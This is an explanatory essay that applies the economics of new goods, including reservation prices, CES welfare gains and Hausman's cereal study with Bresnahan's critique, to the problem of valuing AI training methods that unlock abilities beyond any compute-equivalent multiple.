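# The new-goods problem in price indices as a model for AI methods that unlock new abilities

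## Price indices, effective compute and the gap they share

In economics, the new-goods problem is the difficulty of measuring changes in prices and living standards when new products appear. Comparing two years requires a price for each product in both years, but a new product has no price in the earlier one. The standard theoretical remedy is to estimate the price at which nobody would have bought the product, and treat its arrival as a fall from that price to the actual one.

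Researchers who measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They usually express the value of a better training method as a multiple of computing power, or "compute". A method is worth three times the compute if the older method would need three times as much to get the same result. But some methods may give AI systems abilities that the older method would not produce with any amount of compute, and for those methods there is no finite multiple.

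### Pricing a basket

A price index condenses many price changes into one number. Suppose a household buys only beef and chicken. In the first year both cost $4 a pound, and the household buys 10 pounds of each for $80. In the second year beef costs $9 a pound and chicken still costs $4, so the same basket costs $130. The simplest index, which economists call a Laspeyres index, is the new cost of the old basket divided by its original cost, or 130/80 = 1.625. This overstates the rise in the household's cost of living. Beef is now more expensive relative to chicken, so the household can buy less beef and more chicken and live as well as before on less than $130.

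A cost-of-living index holds well-being fixed instead of the basket. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, give the standard definition: the ratio, between two periods, of the minimum spending that achieves the same level of well-being. The tool behind it is the expenditure function, e(p, u), which is the least spending that reaches well-being u at prices p. With p₀ for the old prices and p₁ for the new ones, the index is

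e(p₁, u) / e(p₀, u).

Calculating the cost-of-living index requires a description of the household's preferences. Suppose its well-being equals the square root of the product of pounds of beef and pounds of chicken, which is 10 in the first year. At the new prices, the cheapest way to stay at 10 is to buy about 6.7 pounds of beef and 15 of chicken, for $120. The cost-of-living index is therefore 120/80, or 1.5. A Paasche index instead compares the cost of this new basket at the new and old prices. The basket would have cost about $87 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is roughly 1.38, which is too low. Bresnahan and Gordon mention beef and chicken as the classic case of this substitution bias.

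Now suppose fish comes on the market in the second year at $5 a pound. The old basket contains no fish, so the Laspeyres index stays at 1.625 however much fish the household eats. The new basket may contain a lot of fish, but calculating what it would have cost in the first year requires a first-year price for fish, and there was none. A statistical office can leave fish out until it has two prices. If fish then falls to $4 in the third year, the index will include that 20 percent drop. However careful the office is, the index will never include the gain from fish becoming available a year earlier.

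The cost-of-living index at least has a place for that gain, though the gain is hard to measure. Bresnahan and Gordon call it a "profound difficulty" to say what the same level of well-being means when a product was unavailable in the earlier period. They describe an old thought experiment in which people choose between spending a thousand dollars from the 1893 catalogue of Sears, Roebuck, the American mail-order retailer, at 1893 prices, and spending it from the 1993 catalogue at 1993 prices. Official indices imply that a person in 1993 needed more than ten times the income of 1893 to live equally well. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would name a much lower multiple, perhaps three, five or seven, because the later catalogue is full of things that nobody in 1893 could buy. This is a guess, and they admit that most people would want to use both catalogues, the old one for steak at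 50 cents a pound and the new one for video recorders. Even so, the size of the error matters to governments, because many US benefits and parts of the tax code follow the consumer price index. According to a congressional estimate they cite, an index growing one percentage point a year more slowly would have cut federal deficits by $634 billion between 1996 and 2005.

The market for AI services has the same problem. Developers sell access to their models at a posted price per token (a fragment of text), and improvement comes mostly through new models that enter at about the price of the ones they surpass. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two ways of indexing those prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index follows each model's own price, so a new model counts only from its second month on sale. This index fell by about 7 percent a year. An index that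 holds measured capability constant fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 59 percent. Half of its cumulative change came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models arrived and the prices of existing ones barely moved. Zhu could recover the decline that the first index missed because old and new models can be measured on the same capability scale, so a new model counts as more of something buyers could already get. Zhu notes that the index does not measure the welfare buyers gained.

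### Compute as a currency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. With a given method, more compute generally yields better performance. We can plot this as a curve, with performance on the vertical axis and compute on a horizontal axis where each step is a tenfold increase.

Suppose an older method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a score of 60 on some test, and a new method needs half that. If the new method also halves the requirement at every other score, the curve of score against compute shifts left by a factor of two. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the older method's compute must grow to match the newer method's result, which here is 2. A laboratory that uses 10²⁴ operations with the new method gets the result that the old method would need 2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach. That larger figure is the laboratory's effective compute,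 defined as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since some base date. The research group Epoch AI, which explains the idea with this picture in its newsletter, warns that it is oversimplified because it assumes the two curves are parallel.

The same shift can also be read vertically, as a rise in capability on a fixed compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both this rise and the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability.

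The best-known measurement of the horizontal kind comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They looked for the least compute needed to train a later network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, a halving every 16 months. They also multiplied the efficiency gain by the growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's level grew 25-fold, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They present this figure as more speculative than the rest of the paper. They interpret it by imagining someone "scaling up" the models of 2012 until they match those of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no cleverer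 ideas.

Hernandez and Brown compared compute to money in the post that their employer, OpenAI, published about the result, though not in the paper itself. They wrote that compute in 2012 is not equal to compute in 2019, much as dollars from different years need adjusting for inflation. The adjustment runs in the opposite direction, since a dollar buys less over time and an operation achieves more. Otherwise they followed the same procedure as price statisticians, who pick something of constant quality, see what it costs at each date, and use the ratio to convert one year's units into another's.

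The term "compute-equivalent gain" has a more exact recipe in Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and these improvements show up on tests with different units. Compute was to serve as a "common currency". The recipe goes as follows:

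1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is the difficult one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and often they could give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. Since it still scored lower, the gain is above 20, but the comparison cannot show how far above. In other cases they extended a fitted line, assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. One such case was Minerva, a language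 model that had extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text and took a majority vote among its own answers. The line gave it a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark. They note that some of these estimates look implausibly high, and suspect that the assumed line does not describe how performance grows.

The multiple also depends on the level of performance or compute at which it is measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, where earlier work had used a single number. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the same study's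 projections for 2017 to 2025, which give a 21,400-fold gain if compute grows as it did historically and a 155-fold gain if it stays at 10¹⁸ operations. Although these gains depend on where they are measured, much as a price index depends on the basket it starts from, they are all finite.

### The missing number

Step 3 of the recipe assumes that C′ exists. If the older method levels off below the performance in question, no amount of compute will reach it, and C′/C has no numerator. Calling the ratio infinite does not help, because two such methods would then have the same ratio and could not be ranked, and multiplying a compute budget by infinity does not give a useful figure for effective compute.

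Hernandez and Brown saw this weakness in their own measure. Their 44-fold gain starts from AlexNet, which reached an accuracy that no earlier system had reached, so it omits the progress that went into AlexNet itself, just as an index that waits for a second price omits the arrival of fish. They suspected that the missing part is the larger one. They thought it might have taken 1,000 times the compute or more to scale up DQN, an early system for playing video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. In more extreme comparisons they expected "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and advised looking at the whole curve instead. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a related problem, that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match current ones, and finds that the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold with the difficulty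 of the threshold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes capability as a function of effective compute, A × T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. It notes that this holds only if progress in methods is "scale-free", meaning that it affects capability only through the product. Under that assumption, a tenfold rise in T can replace any tenfold rise in A. A capability-unlocking method violates the assumption by definition, because it enables an ability that the older method would not reach with any amount of compute.

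Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a similar assumption, that a single quantity can measure research labour. If it could, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all) from efficiency (how much it produces per unit of compute on those tasks). Given his value for how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can perform half the tasks raises research output to at most about six times what the human researchers produce alone, even with unlimited compute.

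Economists have a way around their version of the gap. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes the price of a new good as falling from "infinite", or equivalently from any finite price at which demand would have been zero. The two are equivalent because the cost-of-living index is a ratio of total spending. Even if fish had an infinite price in the first year, a household could reach a given level of well-being by spending a finite amount on other things. The method fails when other goods cannot make up for the missing one. The household in the example above, whose well-being depends on beef multiplied by chicken, would have zero well-being without beef, however much chicken it bought. For that household, the arrival of beef would have infinite value whatever index was used.

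A compute-equivalent gain concerns the compute needed to reach a single result, and it includes no overall total comparable to well-being. To give a capability-unlocking method a finite value as economists do for a new good, we would need an AI counterpart to well-being. This would be an overall aim to which many abilities contribute, so that the older method's abilities could at least partly make up for the one it lacks. It is not obvious that such an aim exists, or who would decide what goes into it.

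Nobody appears to have fully applied the economics of new goods to AI methods. Hernandez and Brown made the comparison with inflation and pointed out what their measure leaves out. Trammell's essay is partly aimed at people who forecast AI, but it is about gross domestic product. Treating a method that unlocks new abilities as a new good combines ideas like these, and each step of the argument needs to be checked separately. The open questions are when this approach gives a finite number and what one could learn about the method from that number.

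## The price at which nobody would buy

The practice of leaving a new product out of an index until it has two prices dates to the 1880s, according to a draft of *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2019). Lehr and Alfred Marshall separately proposed linking each year only to the next and using the products on sale in both. John Maynard Keynes preferred a fixed base year but also restricted the comparison to products on sale in both years.

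In a 1940 paper on measuring a country's real income, John Hicks suggested how to account for the arrival of a new product, using the same approach he took to rationing. A household on rations buys less sugar than it would like at the official price, so that price understates what sugar is worth to it. Hicks replaced it with the higher price at which the household would have chosen exactly its ration. A product that is not yet on sale is like one with a ration of zero, so its price for the earlier period is the one that would "just make the demands for these commodities (from the whole community) equal to zero" (quoted in Diewert and Feenstra 2022, *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*). Economists now call this the reservation price, the lowest price at which demand for a good is zero.

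Hicks did not work out the mathematics. Rothbarth did so a year later in *The Measurement of Changes in Real Income under Conditions of Rationing* (1941), which introduced the term "virtual prices" for the prices at which people would have chosen to consume what they consumed under rationing. Some economists say "choke price" instead. All three terms refer to the same price, but economists still need a way to find it, since by definition nobody has ever bought the product at that price.

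### A worked example

Suppose a new product launches at $4, and a household's monthly demand for it is q = 10 − p, where p is the price in dollars and q is the number of units. The household buys 6 units for $24. At $10 it would buy none, so $10 is the reservation price. The first units are worth almost $10 each to the household and the last ones only a little over $4, but it pays $4 for every one. Its consumer surplus is the most it would have paid for the 6 units minus the $24 it did pay. This equals the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price, ½ × 6 × (10 − 4) = $18.

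An index also needs the household's total spending. Say this is $100 a month, other prices do not change, and the household's demand for the product does not depend on its income. Without the product, it would need $118 to be as well off as it now is on $100. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, defines the exact index as this ratio:

e(p\*, u) / e(p, u) = 118 / 100 = 1.18.

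Here e is the expenditure function, u is today's well-being, p is the list of actual prices, and p\* is the same list with the new product's price replaced by its reservation price. The inverse of the ratio is the cost-of-living index between the period before the launch and the period after it. That index is 100/118, or about 0.85, so the launch lowered the household's cost of living by about 15 percent.

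A statistician who has a reservation price could also use the ordinary formulas, as Hicks intended. The Laspeyres index doesn't reflect the launch, just as it didn't reflect the fish, so it stays at 1.00. The Paasche index uses the new basket, which would have cost $136 at the old prices (6 × $10, plus $76 for everything else), so it comes to 100/136, or about 0.74. This is too low because it values all six units at $10, when only the very first was worth that much. The true index lies between the two.

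### Why well-being has to stay constant

The example assumed that income does not affect demand for the product. Usually it does, and then there are two demand curves to choose from.

The ordinary demand curve, which economists call Marshallian, describes a household with a fixed money income. As the price rises, the household buys less, both because the product has become expensive relative to other things and because the household has become poorer. The second reason causes trouble because the index is supposed to measure how much money would keep the household as well off as before, and the household becomes worse off as it moves along this curve.

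The other curve, named after Hicks, describes a household that receives just enough extra money at each step to stay at the same well-being. Suppose it is buying 6 units and the price goes up by a cent. Six more cents would let it buy exactly what it bought before. It could do slightly better by switching a little of its spending, but for a small enough price change this saving is negligible. So the extra money needed for each small step equals the size of the step times the quantity bought at that point. Adding up the steps from the actual price p to the reservation price p\* gives

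e(p\*, u) − e(p, u) = the area under the Hicksian demand curve between p and p\*.

This is why an area on a demand diagram can represent the amount of money a household would need. The area under the ordinary curve only approximates that amount. Hausman criticizes the original index-number approach of Hicks and Rothbarth for also being only approximately correct.

Economists can't observe the Hicksian curve directly, because nobody compensates households as prices rise. They estimate the ordinary demand curve from sales, then calculate the Hicksian curve from it by solving an equation that links demand to the expenditure function. Hausman points out that once the demand curve for the new good is specified, the expenditure function follows without further assumptions. All the difficulty is in specifying the demand curve, particularly above the highest price that buyers have faced.

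### An infinite reservation price with a finite gain

A straight-line demand curve has to meet the price axis somewhere. Many of the curves that economists use never do. A common one has constant elasticity,

q = k p^(−σ),

where k is a constant that sets the scale. A 1 percent rise in price lowers the quantity by about σ percent, whether the product costs $4 or $4 million. Buyers always take a little, perhaps a millionth of a unit, and so the reservation price is infinite.

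This ruins the Paasche calculation, since the new basket would have cost an infinite amount at the old prices. But the consumer surplus can still be finite. If σ = 2 and the curve passes through the same launch point as before, 6 units at $4, then k is 96. The area to the left of the curve is $12 between prices of $4 and $8, $6 between $8 and $16, and $3 between $16 and $32. Each doubling of the price adds half as much as the one before, because the price range is twice as wide but the quantity has fallen to a quarter. The total over all prices above $4 is $24.

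The general result takes one integral. The surplus is the area from the actual price p to infinity:

∫ k x^(−σ) dx = k p^(1−σ) / (σ − 1) = pq / (σ − 1), if σ is greater than 1.

Dividing by the household's total spending, and writing s for the share of it that goes on the new good, gives a gain of

s / (σ − 1).

With σ = 2, the surplus equals what the household spends on the product, as in the example. With σ = 3, it is half that. *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition* (Feenstra, 2009) uses the same ratio to show that an infinite reservation price does not necessarily prevent measurement.

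It still seems odd to base an estimate on prices that run to infinity, but how much this matters depends on σ. The share of the surplus that comes from prices above m times the actual price is m^(1−σ). If σ is 3, prices more than ten times the actual one contribute only 1 percent of the total, so the shape of the demand curve there hardly matters. If σ is 1.2, they contribute 63 percent, so the estimate depends mostly on how people would behave at prices that no one has charged.

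Diewert and Feenstra remark that an infinite reservation price "seems high", and that the constant-elasticity method may overstate the gain for this reason. Hausman later proposed a more cautious alternative: draw a straight line that touches the demand curve at the point where buyers actually are, and measure the triangle under it. At that point, a demand elasticity of σ means that the line climbs from p to a reservation price of p(1 + 1/σ). The triangle therefore has a height of p/σ and a width of q. Its area is pq/(2σ), and as a share of total spending the gain is

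s / (2σ).

The product in the linear example has an elasticity of 4/6, or two-thirds, at its launch price. The formula gives $24 / (2 × ⅔) = $18, which is exact because the demand curve is a straight line.

When the true demand curve gets flatter as quantity rises and steeper as price rises, it lies above the line except where the two touch, so the triangle is a lower bound. The table gives rounded figures from Diewert and Feenstra's comparison for a new product that takes 10 percent of spending. The last column comes from a full model of preferences.

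| σ | Straight line, s/(2σ) | Constant elasticity, s/(σ − 1) | Exact CES gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The straight line always gives less than half of the constant-elasticity figure, and a quarter of it at σ = 2. Both curves pass through the observed price and quantity with the same slope, so the whole difference comes from their shapes at higher prices, where there may be no data.

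The larger figure can also arguably be treated as an upper bound. *Consumer Surplus from Suppliers* (Baqaee, Burstein and colleagues, 2023) shows that constant elasticity gives the largest possible surplus for a given elasticity at the actual price, provided that buyers become more sensitive to price as the price rises. This condition, known as Marshall's second law of demand, is plausible for most products but not guaranteed. If it holds and the demand curve also bends the usual way, the gain from a product with s = 0.1 and σ = 3 is between 1.7 and 5 percent of spending. That range is wide, but both ends are finite and can be calculated without knowing the reservation price.

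Baqaee and colleagues also checked the size of the surplus without extending a demand curve. They studied Belgian manufacturing firms as buyers of inputs, and treated an unavailable input as one with an infinite price. A firm's output has units, unlike a household's well-being, so the gain from a new supplier can be measured as a fall in marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. They looked at suppliers that started up or shut down and for whom the firm was only a small customer, so that the firm's own troubles were unlikely to be the cause. When suppliers accounting for 1 percent of a firm's costs disappeared, its marginal cost rose by about 0.3 percent. Under constant elasticity, this corresponds to a σ of roughly 4.5.

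### The exact result

A demand curve for one product leaves out the household's other choices. An exact index requires a model of preferences over everything the household buys, usually constant elasticity of substitution (CES).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. If beef becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to chicken and a household at constant well-being cuts its ratio of beef to chicken by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. In a CES model, the same σ applies to every pair of goods. When σ is zero, the household wants goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and as σ approaches infinity, the goods become interchangeable. Holding well-being constant, the elasticity of demand for one good is σ(1 − s), where s is the good's share of spending, so σ is close to the demand elasticity in the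 last few paragraphs when that share is small.

CES well-being from quantities q₁, q₂ and so on is

U = [a₁q₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂q₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where the a's are weights for how much the household likes each good. The least spending that buys one unit of this well-being is

e(p) = [b₁p₁^(1−σ) + b₂p₂^(1−σ) + …]^(1/(1−σ)),

with each b equal to the matching a raised to the power σ. Call the sum inside the brackets S. A good's share of spending turns out to be its own term divided by S. So if good 1 is the new product and has share s, its term is sS, and the terms for all the other goods add up to (1 − s)S.

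Now take the new product away by raising its price to infinity. When σ is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − σ is negative, so the product's term shrinks to zero and the sum falls from S to (1 − s)S. The spending needed for the same well-being therefore rises by the factor

[(1 − s)S]^(1/(1−σ)) / S^(1/(1−σ)) = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

Conversely, the product's arrival multiplies the cost of living by (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)). With s = 0.1 and σ = 3, this is the square root of 0.9, or 0.949, so the cost of living falls by 5.1 percent. Equivalently, a household that lost the product would need 5.4 percent more money to make up for it. The table above reports the second figure.

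For small shares, the exact gain is very close to s/(σ − 1), the first term in its expansion. The choice of demand curve also makes little difference when the share is small. At σ = 2 and s = 0.1, the Hicksian curve gives a gain of 11.1 percent and the ordinary curve from the same preferences gives 10.5 percent. The gap is wider for a product that takes half of all spending, where the same σ gives 100 percent and 69 percent.

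Feenstra worked out this approach in the working paper *New Goods and Index Numbers*, an early version of an article of 1994, to measure what American buyers gained as new countries began supplying six kinds of imports. His formula also covers products that disappear. It starts with an ordinary price index for the goods on sale in both periods, and multiplies it by

(λ₁ / λ₀)^(1/(σ−1)),

where λ₁ is the share of later spending that goes on those common goods, and λ₀ is their share of earlier spending. Suppose new products take 10 percent of spending this year, and products that have since vanished took 4 percent last year. Then λ₁ is 0.90, λ₀ is 0.96, and with σ = 3 the turnover of products lowers the cost of living by about 3 percent.

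Much of the formula's popularity comes from needing only spending shares and σ, with no reservation price and no data on the new product from before its launch. But the same σ describes both how buyers respond to a sale this week and how they would respond if the product cost a thousand times as much, and there is no reason why these should match. In Diewert and Feenstra's test on frozen juice, the CES gain was about six times as large as the gain from a more flexible model in which demand does reach zero at a finite price.

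### When nothing can make up for the loss

Everything in the last two subsections required σ to be greater than 1. To see what happens when it isn't, we can return to the household that buys 10 pounds of beef and 10 pounds of chicken at $4 a pound. Its well-being was the square root of beef times chicken, which is the CES case with σ = 1 and equal weights. The table shows what the household would have to spend to stay as well off as it was on $80 if the price of beef kept rising while chicken stayed at $4. It also shows the same for two similar households, one with a higher σ and one with a lower σ.

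| Price of beef | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| $400 | $158 | $800 | $2,420 |
| $40,000 | $160 | $8,000 | $204,020 |
| No beef at any price | $160 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The household with σ = 2 is as well off with 40 pounds of chicken as with 10 pounds of each meat, so it never needs more than $160 to stay that well off, however expensive beef becomes. When beef reaches $400, the household has almost stopped buying it, and a further hundredfold increase raises the amount it needs by less than $2. The amount the other two households need has no upper limit. The household with σ = 1 always spends half its budget on beef, and the one with σ = 0.5 spends a growing share on it as the price rises.

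When σ is below 1, the exponent on each quantity in the CES formula for well-being is negative. As the amount of beef falls toward zero, its term grows without limit. The outer exponent is also negative, so well-being falls to zero however much chicken there is. At σ = 1 the formula becomes a product of the quantities, so well-being is again zero if any quantity is zero. Economists call a good essential if well-being is zero without it. Feenstra excludes the whole range of σ from 0 to 1 because every good would be essential and the gain from a new one would be infinite.

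The formula (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)) still gives a finite number when σ is below 1. For a good with half of all spending and σ = 0.5, it gives 4, which would mean the new product had quadrupled the cost of living. The number is meaningless because the derivation relies on the missing good's term shrinking to zero, and when σ is below 1 that term grows to infinity.

The gain is finite once σ exceeds 1, but it is still implausibly large when σ is only slightly higher. If a household lost a product that took 10 percent of its spending, it would need nearly three times its present budget to be as well off with a σ of 1.1, and more than 37,000 times with a σ of 1.01. When σ is this close to 1, a small error in it can change the estimated gain by orders of magnitude.

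A product can have an elasticity below 1 in the sales data without being essential. Demand in the linear example had an elasticity of two-thirds at the launch price, but the surplus was only $18, because along a straight line the elasticity rises with the price until nobody buys. A constant-elasticity curve through the same point, with the same elasticity of two-thirds, would have given an infinite surplus. Whether the surplus is finite depends on how demand behaves as the price rises without limit. Greenwood and Kopecky (2007), in *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, mention mobile phones as a product for which Hausman estimated an elasticity below 1. People managed without mobile phones until the late twentieth century, so constant elasticity is the wrong assumption for this product.

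Greenwood and Kopecky's own solution is to add a small constant to the quantity of computers in the household's preferences, as though everyone already had a tiny amount of computing for free. The first computer a household buys then has a large but finite value to it. The household buys none above a certain price, and that price rises with income, so richer households start buying sooner. The gain is finite even when the elasticity is below 1. In a later version, Kopecky and Greenwood (2011) estimate the gain from personal computers at 2 to 3 percent of consumption spending.

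The constant keeps the estimated gain finite, so its size matters. Greenwood and Kopecky choose it so that their model predicts no purchases in 1977, the year of the first mass-market personal computers. In the 2010 revision of their paper, preferences are nearly logarithmic and computers carry a weight of 0.6 percent. With those values, a constant one-tenth as large would raise the estimated gain by about 1.4 percentage points, and each further tenfold cut would add about the same amount. The gain grows without limit as the constant approaches zero, but so slowly that even a rough estimate of the right constant is useful. That estimate has to come from outside the formula, such as from a year in which the product existed and almost nobody bought it.

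Essential goods cause no such trouble when the new product is only a cheaper version of an old one, because buyers already had the good. Baqaee and colleagues consider a new supplier who sells a perfect substitute for an existing product. Nobody would pay the newcomer more than the old supplier charges, so the old price is the reservation price, and the area under the demand curve counts only up to that price. If σ is 1 and the newcomer charges half as much, the surplus is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69 percent, of what buyers now spend on the good.

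## Estimating the reservation price from sales data

To estimate a reservation price, economists fit a demand curve to the prices buyers paid and extend it upward until demand reaches zero. The best-known estimate is for a breakfast cereal.

General Mills launched Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in 1989, when it already sold plain Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Hausman picked the brand because it was so similar to those two that it might have added almost nothing for shoppers. If they gained a lot even from this brand, price indices that ignore new brands could be very inaccurate. Cereal makers introduced about 190 brands between 1980 and 1992. Most did badly, and companies had already dropped more than half, but brands less than ten years old still accounted for about a quarter of all cereal eaten.

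### The demand for one cereal

Hausman had checkout records from supermarkets in seven metropolitan areas, which gave the price and pounds sold of each brand in each of 137 weeks. With more than a hundred brands on sale, each one's sales could depend on the price of every other, which makes over 10,000 separate effects to estimate. He reduced the number by splitting the shopper's decision into three levels:

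1. How much cereal to buy, given income and the price of cereal relative to other goods.
2. How to divide cereal spending among adult cereals such as Shredded Wheat, children's cereals such as Trix, and family cereals such as Cheerios and Corn Flakes.
3. How to divide spending on family cereals among nine brands.

He estimated the third level first. From the results he calculated a price index for each type of cereal and used those indices as the prices at the second level.

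At the third level, each brand i has an equation for its share of spending on family cereals:

sᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ log(y/P) + γᵢ₁ log p₁ + γᵢ₂ log p₂ + …

Here y is spending on family cereals, P is their price index, and p₁ to p₉ are the prices of the nine brands. Each pair of brands has its own γ, so Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios can compete more closely with Honey-Nut Cheerios than with Raisin Bran. A CES model would treat all the brands as equally close substitutes.

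The equation also implies that a brand has a finite reservation price. If nothing else changes, the brand's share falls almost linearly as the logarithm of its own price rises, so it must reach zero at some finite price. The data help determine the level of that price, but it exists because of the equation's form.

To estimate the γ's, Hausman needed price changes that were unrelated to local demand. If something makes shoppers in Boston want more of a brand and stores there raise its price, price and sales rise together, and buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Hausman therefore used the brand's prices in the other six cities to predict its price changes in Boston. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. A rise in the cost of making a cereal tends to raise its price everywhere, but a local event in Boston doesn't affect prices in Chicago, so the predicted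 part of Boston's price changes should reflect costs. This only works if nothing shifts demand in several cities at once.

The average price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios was $3.48 a pound, and the estimated elasticity of demand at that price was about 2.2. Hausman's best estimate of the reservation price was $7.14, with a standard error of $1.33 and a 95 percent confidence interval whose lower bound was $4.75. He estimated the consumer surplus at about $32,000 a week in the average city, or $78.1 million a year nationwide, which is 31 cents per person.

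Prices in the data varied by about 50 percent, but none was as high as $7.14, so the top of the demand curve extrapolates the equation to prices with no sales. Hausman therefore also calculated a lower bound from the straight line that touches the curve at the average price. This gave reservation prices between $5.55 and $5.94, with a standard error of about 15 cents. He also fitted a CES model to the same data. It gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.13, an infinite reservation price and a surplus about three times his main estimate. He considered this unrealistically high.

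The formulas in the previous section provide a rough check on Hausman's estimates. His reported sales and market shares imply that shoppers in the average city spent about $71,000 a week on the brand, so his main estimate is about 46 cents of surplus per dollar spent. With an elasticity of 2.2, a straight-line demand curve gives 23 cents and a constant-elasticity curve gives 83 cents. All three curves have about the same slope at the price shoppers were paying, yet the highest gain is almost four times the lowest. The constant-elasticity figure is less than twice the main estimate, but Hausman's own CES calculation gave three times the main estimate, and he does not explain why.

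### From one brand to the whole index

Hausman claimed that the official price index for cereal was 20 to 25 percent too high because it ignored new brands. He started with one new brand, which had 1.6 percent of cereal sales. Since its reservation price was about twice its actual price, he treated its launch as a halving of its price. Leaving out that fall in price makes the index too high by roughly the brand's share of sales. He then applied the same reasoning to all the brands introduced over ten years, which together had a quarter of the market, and arrived at 25 percent. This assumes that the other new brands also had reservation prices of about twice their actual prices, and that they cost about the same as older brands. Hausman calls these assumptions "perhaps unrealistic".

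Like the Paasche index in the previous section, the calculation also overstates the gain by valuing every pound of cereal at the reservation price. At 46 cents of surplus per dollar spent, brands with a quarter of the market would produce a gain of about 11 percent of cereal spending, accumulated over ten years. That is less than half of Hausman's figure.

The lower figure of 20 percent allows for the market power of General Mills. When the company raises the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios, some of the shoppers who stop buying them now switch to its Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, so it loses less money and has a reason to charge more for its older brands. Hausman calculated that the launch would raise the price of plain Cheerios by about 1 cent a pound and Honey-Nut Cheerios by about 8 cents. This would cost shoppers about $4,600 a week in the average city and reduce the national surplus to $66.8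 million a year. His records began after the launch, so he could not check whether prices had gone up.

### Bresnahan's objections

Timothy Bresnahan, who co-edited the volume containing Hausman's chapter, found it hard to believe that what he called a "me, too" product was such a poor substitute for existing cereals. In his comment, printed with the chapter, he accepted the three levels and praised the flexible equations for individual brands, but objected to the instruments and the treatment of competition.

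Prices in other cities are good instruments only if no event shifts demand for a brand across the country. Bresnahan thought this implausible for nationally advertised products. A successful campaign would make shoppers everywhere want more of the brand, and stores everywhere might respond by charging more. Higher prices in Chicago would then predict higher prices in Boston, but the campaign would keep Boston sales from falling. An economist who attributed the price rises to costs would conclude that buyers hardly care about price. The estimated demand curve would be too steep, so the estimates of the reservation price and the surplus would both be too high.

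Bresnahan derives the bias for a market with many products. With a single product, the algebra is short. Suppose demand in every city is

q = a − bp + e,

where e is a nationwide shift in demand, and the seller has a constant cost of c per unit. The price that maximizes profit is

p = (a + e)/(2b) + c/2.

The price therefore moves with demand as well as cost. Let w be the fraction of the nationwide variance in price that comes from demand. If these shifts are unrelated to changes in cost, using prices in other cities as the instrument gives a slope of

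−b(1 − 2w)

when the true slope is −b. If w is 0.2, the estimated response of sales to price is only 60 percent of the true response. With a straight-line demand curve, the surplus then comes out 1.67 times too large, as does the gap between the reservation price and the actual price. If w is 0.5, buyers appear not to respond to price at all.

Hausman's partial defence was that if supermarkets set their prices before they know about a shift in demand, the shift can't influence those prices. Bresnahan thought it unwise to assume this timing without evidence, since retailers may hear about advertising campaigns in advance. He also listed the slow acceptance of a new brand among the nationwide shifts in demand that would cause bias. Hausman's data began in January 1990, soon after the launch, when many shoppers may still have been getting to know the brand.

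On competition, Bresnahan objected that Hausman had held the prices of Kellogg and other rivals fixed. A new brand takes customers from rivals, and they usually respond by cutting prices, which benefits shoppers. Bresnahan expected this effect to matter far more than General Mills' own price rises, and he doubted that General Mills would necessarily raise its prices at all. Once some buyers of Honey-Nut Cheerios have switched to the new brand, the company gains less from raising the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios. If demand is linear and the company has two products, this exactly cancels the incentive Hausman described. The adjustment from $78.1 million to $66.8 million could therefore be in the wrong direction.

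Hausman later repeated in *New Products and Price Indices* that the reservation price was about twice the actual price and that the cereal index might be about 25 percent too high. He did not respond to Bresnahan there.

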